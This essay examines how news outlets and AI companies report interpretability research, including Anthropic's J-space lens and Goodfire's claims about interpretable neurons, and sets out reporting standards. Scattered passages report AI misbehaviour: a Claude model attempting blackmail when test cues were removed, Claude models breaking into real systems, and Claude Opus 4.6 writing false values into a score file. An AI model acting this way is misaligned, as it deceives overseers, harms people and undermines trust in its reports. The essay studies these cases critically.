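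Anthropic's summary leaves out most of the failures. It reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed four different answers, but not that similar swaps across several categories gave the intended answer in only 40 percent of 192 trials. It also reports that Claude could name an injected concept such as "lightning", and that this result "held across many injected concepts". In the paper, Claude named the concept in 54 percent of trials, after the researchers had begun its reply with a claim that it had noticed a thought.

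Public accounts also simplified other details. Anthropic writes that the J-space holds "a few dozen concepts at a time". But when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at once.

Anthropic also lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space, and The Decoder reports that Claude still "answers simple factual questions" without it. But Claude did badly on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA without the J-space, which a reader of either article would not expect.

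When the researchers removed signs of test awareness, Claude sometimes attempted blackmail, and Anthropic concluded that Claude's earlier good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing about the test. The Decoder drops the "may" and states that the behaviour "partly depends" on that knowledge. Neither article gives the blackmail rate, which was 13 of 180 runs.

The Decoder introduced an error when it reported that Claude attributed a Spanish passage to Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The researchers had asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language as the passage, so Claude never said who wrote the passage itself.

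A caption in The Decoder says that the J-space "causally controls" Claude's thinking, which is too broad. The swaps show that later computations use the J-space for some answers, but Claude continued the Spanish passage normally after a swap that changed its answers about the passage's language.

In other places, The Decoder gives more detail than Anthropic. Anthropic reports only that dishonest behaviour became less common after the researchers trained a model to reflect on ethical principles. The Decoder names the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that its rate of fabricated answers fell from 0.25 to 0.07 and its rate of attempted deception from 0.38 to 0.05.

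Anthropic made it easier for others to check the work by releasing code and a demonstration on open models. It also invited outside commentaries, one of which described a replication with several failures. Its researchers have since revised the lens, so the word lists in the July articles come from one version of it and could change with the next.

### How did consciousness enter the headlines?

Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* begins with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. Claude wrote only the numbers. The Decoder shows that the lens meanwhile produced words including "counting" and "consciousness".

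The appearance of "consciousness" is less striking than it looks, because the instruction to introspect could have produced the word by itself. When the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruit while it copied a sentence, the lens showed "orange". To find out whether counting had anything to do with the result, they could ask Claude to count while thinking about gardening. If "garden" appeared instead of "consciousness", that would suggest the word reflects the topic of the instruction and isn't evidence about Claude's awareness.

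Anthropic's position depends on a distinction between two kinds of consciousness that is hard to convey in a headline. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for the capacity to have experiences. A thought is "access-conscious" if its owner can report it, reason with it and use it to guide behaviour. Anthropic thinks its results provide substantial evidence about access consciousness but don't show that Claude can have experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether access consciousness implies phenomenal consciousness.

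The connection to consciousness was already present in the research and in Anthropic's summary of it. The summary opens by comparing the reader's conscious and unconscious brain activity, and a theory of consciousness inspired the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache called the result "a landmark in consciousness research". The Decoder quotes them, but when it asks what the work means for the consciousness debate, it answers "Not much, really." It then describes what Dehaene and Naccache think Claude lacks, such as a body that can signal pain and the spontaneous brain activity that changes under anaesthesia.

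Another experiment could easily have produced a misleading headline. The researchers asked Claude to describe what it was like to be itself, and suppressed the J-space while it answered. The reply was still fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described someone else's experience in an imagined scene, so Anthropic concludes that the J-space supports writing about experience in general. Without this second test, the first result might have suggested that the researchers had switched off an inner life.

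### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. He thinks that the concepts sharing a neuron are usually related, and that people who saw superposition had missed the connection.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of two unrelated things, cats and cars. He now says it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

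Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to respond to one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron mixed two unrelated patterns.

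His main figures come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him as reporting that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The word "pole" is easy to overlook. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream:

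activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, if the gate value is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other number is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction, and the audit counts these two poles separately. A neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs in total, so the result does not mean that 90 percent of neurons have a single meaning.

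People made the progress look larger than it was by comparing the 90 percent figure for Qwen3-32B with Cammarata's earlier work. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is an older and much smaller model, and thezvi warns that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70 percent have just one main meaning. The sample is large enough, since its result should be within about 4 percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time. Sample size matters less here than who decides what counts as one meaning and how strictly they judge it.

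### Praise and objections

The most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI. Dean Ball wrote that this might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". A colleague who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi also quotes, observed that the praise he saw came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was fine.

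Ball's longer piece in Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, includes caveats that his post on the day left out. He writes that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them, and that the field is still very far from solving interpretability.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his complaints that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

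Ball invented an example to explain the essay, and it also shows why the definition matters. His imaginary neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random until someone points out that Italy produces all five. This explanation could be a real discovery about the neuron, but a clever person can find something in common between almost any five objects, so it has to predict cases that nobody used to find it. If the explanation is right, the neuron should also respond to Italian coffee machines but not to German sports cars.

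Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. He had earlier written that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". The revised claim is easier to defend but contradicts the 2020 paper less.

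Nanda also pointed out that even correct labels for individual neurons might not reveal what the neurons do together. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but its logic is sound. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so labeling every neuron correctly would still leave most combinations unexamined.

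This helps explain why Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, gave such a different number. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Hilton thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata estimated how many neuron poles have one main job, while Hilton was talking about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. They could both be right, because someone could know the main job of many neuron poles without being able to explain how they work together.

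Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. That seems too harsh if he meant there was no evidence, because Cammarata had examined neurons in several models. The criticism is fairer to Cammarata's most ambitious suggestion, that studying a network's own parts might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata called that idea highly speculative. He also told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

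News outlets varied in how prominently they presented the caveats. The headline of Xataka's Spanish article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* says that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the text calls the essay a research hypothesis and not a definitive demonstration. IBTimes UK put Nanda's objection directly under its headline. Hindustan Times ended its article by calling the work "a mere glimmer of light".

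### What did the companion paper measure?

Goodfire published its technical results on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than the Qwen3-32B model in the essay. The newer Qwen3.6 model is a mixture of experts, in which only some of the MLPs process each token.

Researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any one time by ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of their activations during each run of the model. The language-modelling loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies mostly on its strongest activations for ordinary text, which makes explaining neurons a smaller task.

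It is still an average, so it can hide serious damage in a few places. Suppose the original loss was 2 and all the damage fell on one token in a hundred. The average would rise by 0.058, but the loss on each affected token would rise by 5.8, so the model would give the correct token about one three-hundredth of its previous probability. A rare behaviour that depends on weak activations could disappear with little effect on the average, and rare behaviours are often the important ones for safety research.

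Tigges and colleagues then traced what makes each neuron active and which later components use its output. They grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This supports the essay's general picture, but "most" is a weaker claim than 90 percent, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

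Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a language model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description can pass it while being too broad. If a neuron responded to Colorado but not Utah, the description "places in the American West" would still separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test would include near misses, such as passages about Utah.

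In a second, more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then used the description to estimate how active the neuron should have been at each token, and put those estimates back into the model. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is better evidence than a labelling score, because a description that sounds right but gives the wrong values would not improve the model's predictions.

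They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a good test of whether a description works outside the examples that produced it, but text written to produce extreme activations doesn't show how a neuron behaves at ordinary activation levels.

The companion paper supports the essay's general argument much better than the essay did, but it doesn't confirm the 90 percent figure for Qwen3-32B. It mostly concerns what information a neuron carries and whether the model uses it. None of these tests checked for a goal or an agent.

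### Public statements about motive

Companies also have to explain why their models behaved badly. According to thezvi, Anthropic sent Congress a letter about the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, describing them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the letter and wrote that Anthropic later walked this back. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the letter was one of several things that could have been handled better.

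The quoted sentence combines two questions, how the models could reach the internet and why they continued when they saw evidence that the systems were real. The misconfiguration explains only the first.

The denial of misaligned goals may still be correct, and Anthropic's later investigation did not contradict it. But a model can behave dangerously without having any goal of its own, and the sentence in the letter allows only for a human mistake or a model with bad goals. It therefore excludes the investigation's main conclusion, that Claude Mythos 5 had been reckless.

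Anthropic's statements about the J-space sometimes err in the other direction. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that contained the score. The lens gave "realistic" while the model was deciding to make the edit and "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. Anthropic writes of the model that the lens "reveals its intentions", and suggests that "realistic" probably reflects an intent to make the data look plausible.

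The edit itself is the best evidence of misbehaviour here. "Manipulation" adds some evidence that the model represented the edit as improper. "Realistic" adds less, since a model might represent how plausible numbers look without using this to choose them. To test whether the model did use it, the researchers could remove "realistic" and see whether the invented values became less plausible. They could also tell the model that nobody would look at the values and see whether it stopped trying to make them believable.

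A similar dispute concerns the term "sleeper agent" for a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, since the trained response need not involve a goal or waiting for the right moment.

### Should reports use mental vocabulary?

Words such as "plans" and "notices" are short and can help readers make correct predictions. A reader told that "Claude planned to end the line with 'rabbit'" would expect that changing the planned word would change the whole line, and it usually did. It is more exact to say that features for a candidate word were active at the newline and influenced later tokens, but that description is too technical for most newspaper readers.

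Writers often signal that they don't mean mental terms literally. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the rhyme experiment in 2025 and put "thinking" in quotation marks. The article was less cautious about the method, saying that researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. The researchers said that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

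The main objection to describing language models in mental terms is that it can imply an agent that nobody tested for. If a person plans a rhyme, we can assume that the same person remembers the plan and cares how the poem turns out, but evidence that a language model plans a rhyme doesn't justify those assumptions about the model. The table compares three published phrases with the observations behind them.

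| Phrase | What the researchers observed | What the phrase adds |
|---|---|---|
| A "hidden inner monologue" (The Decoder) | Lists of tokens at each layer and position | Connected speech by a single speaker |
| A "malicious goal was evident" (Anthropic) | Words such as "fraud" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests | A goal, although the subject of the model's training documents explains at least part of the result |
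| Planning with "rabbit" "in mind" (Time) | Features for "rabbit" that were active before the line began and affected its words | Possibly a comparison of different lines, which nobody tested |

Anthropic also writes that researchers can now distinguish decisions Claude made "deliberately" from those that happened automatically. The experiments distinguished tasks that depend on the J-space from tasks that don't. Calling the first kind deliberate suggests that something weighed alternatives, but a fixed chain of steps could use the J-space without weighing any.

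Cammarata regards "deception" as a useful starting point, but he expects that everyday words won't match the structure of the parts of a network that contribute to deceptive behaviour. If he is right, a reported "deception circuit" might be several mechanisms that researchers would need to treat differently.

A report can avoid mental words and still be inaccurate. Anthropic's letter to Congress used the plain technical term "misconfiguration", which gave an incomplete account of what the models did. A mental verb does little harm if the next sentence describes the experiment. For example, "Claude noticed that it was in a test" is acceptable shorthand if the reader then learns that words such as "fictional" appeared in its activations, and that removing them changed its behaviour in 7 percent of runs.

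### What a report should state

A few details would have prevented most of the problems described here, and they would fit into a short article:

1. The exact model. The Goodfire essay and its companion paper studied different Qwen models, and the 70 percent figure came from GPT-2 XL.
2. How many prompts the researchers used and how they chose them. A demonstration on one memorable prompt may be the best of many attempts.
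3. How strong the intervention was compared with the model's normal activity.
4. What happened in the comparison condition, such as a random direction, an untrained network or a simple instruction in the prompt.
5. How often the experiment failed, and on what kinds of prompt.
6. Which of the five claims the result supports, from the presence of information in the activations up to the existence of an agent.

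For the spider experiment, a report could read: "Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 questions that require an unstated middle step. They swapped the strengths of two internal patterns, such as those for 'spider' and 'ant', and the answer changed as intended 70 percent of the time. In a related test on 90 questions, swapping the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space worked 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest of the representation. The model uses these patterns to answer such questions. The researchers did not test whether the patterns belong to an agent."
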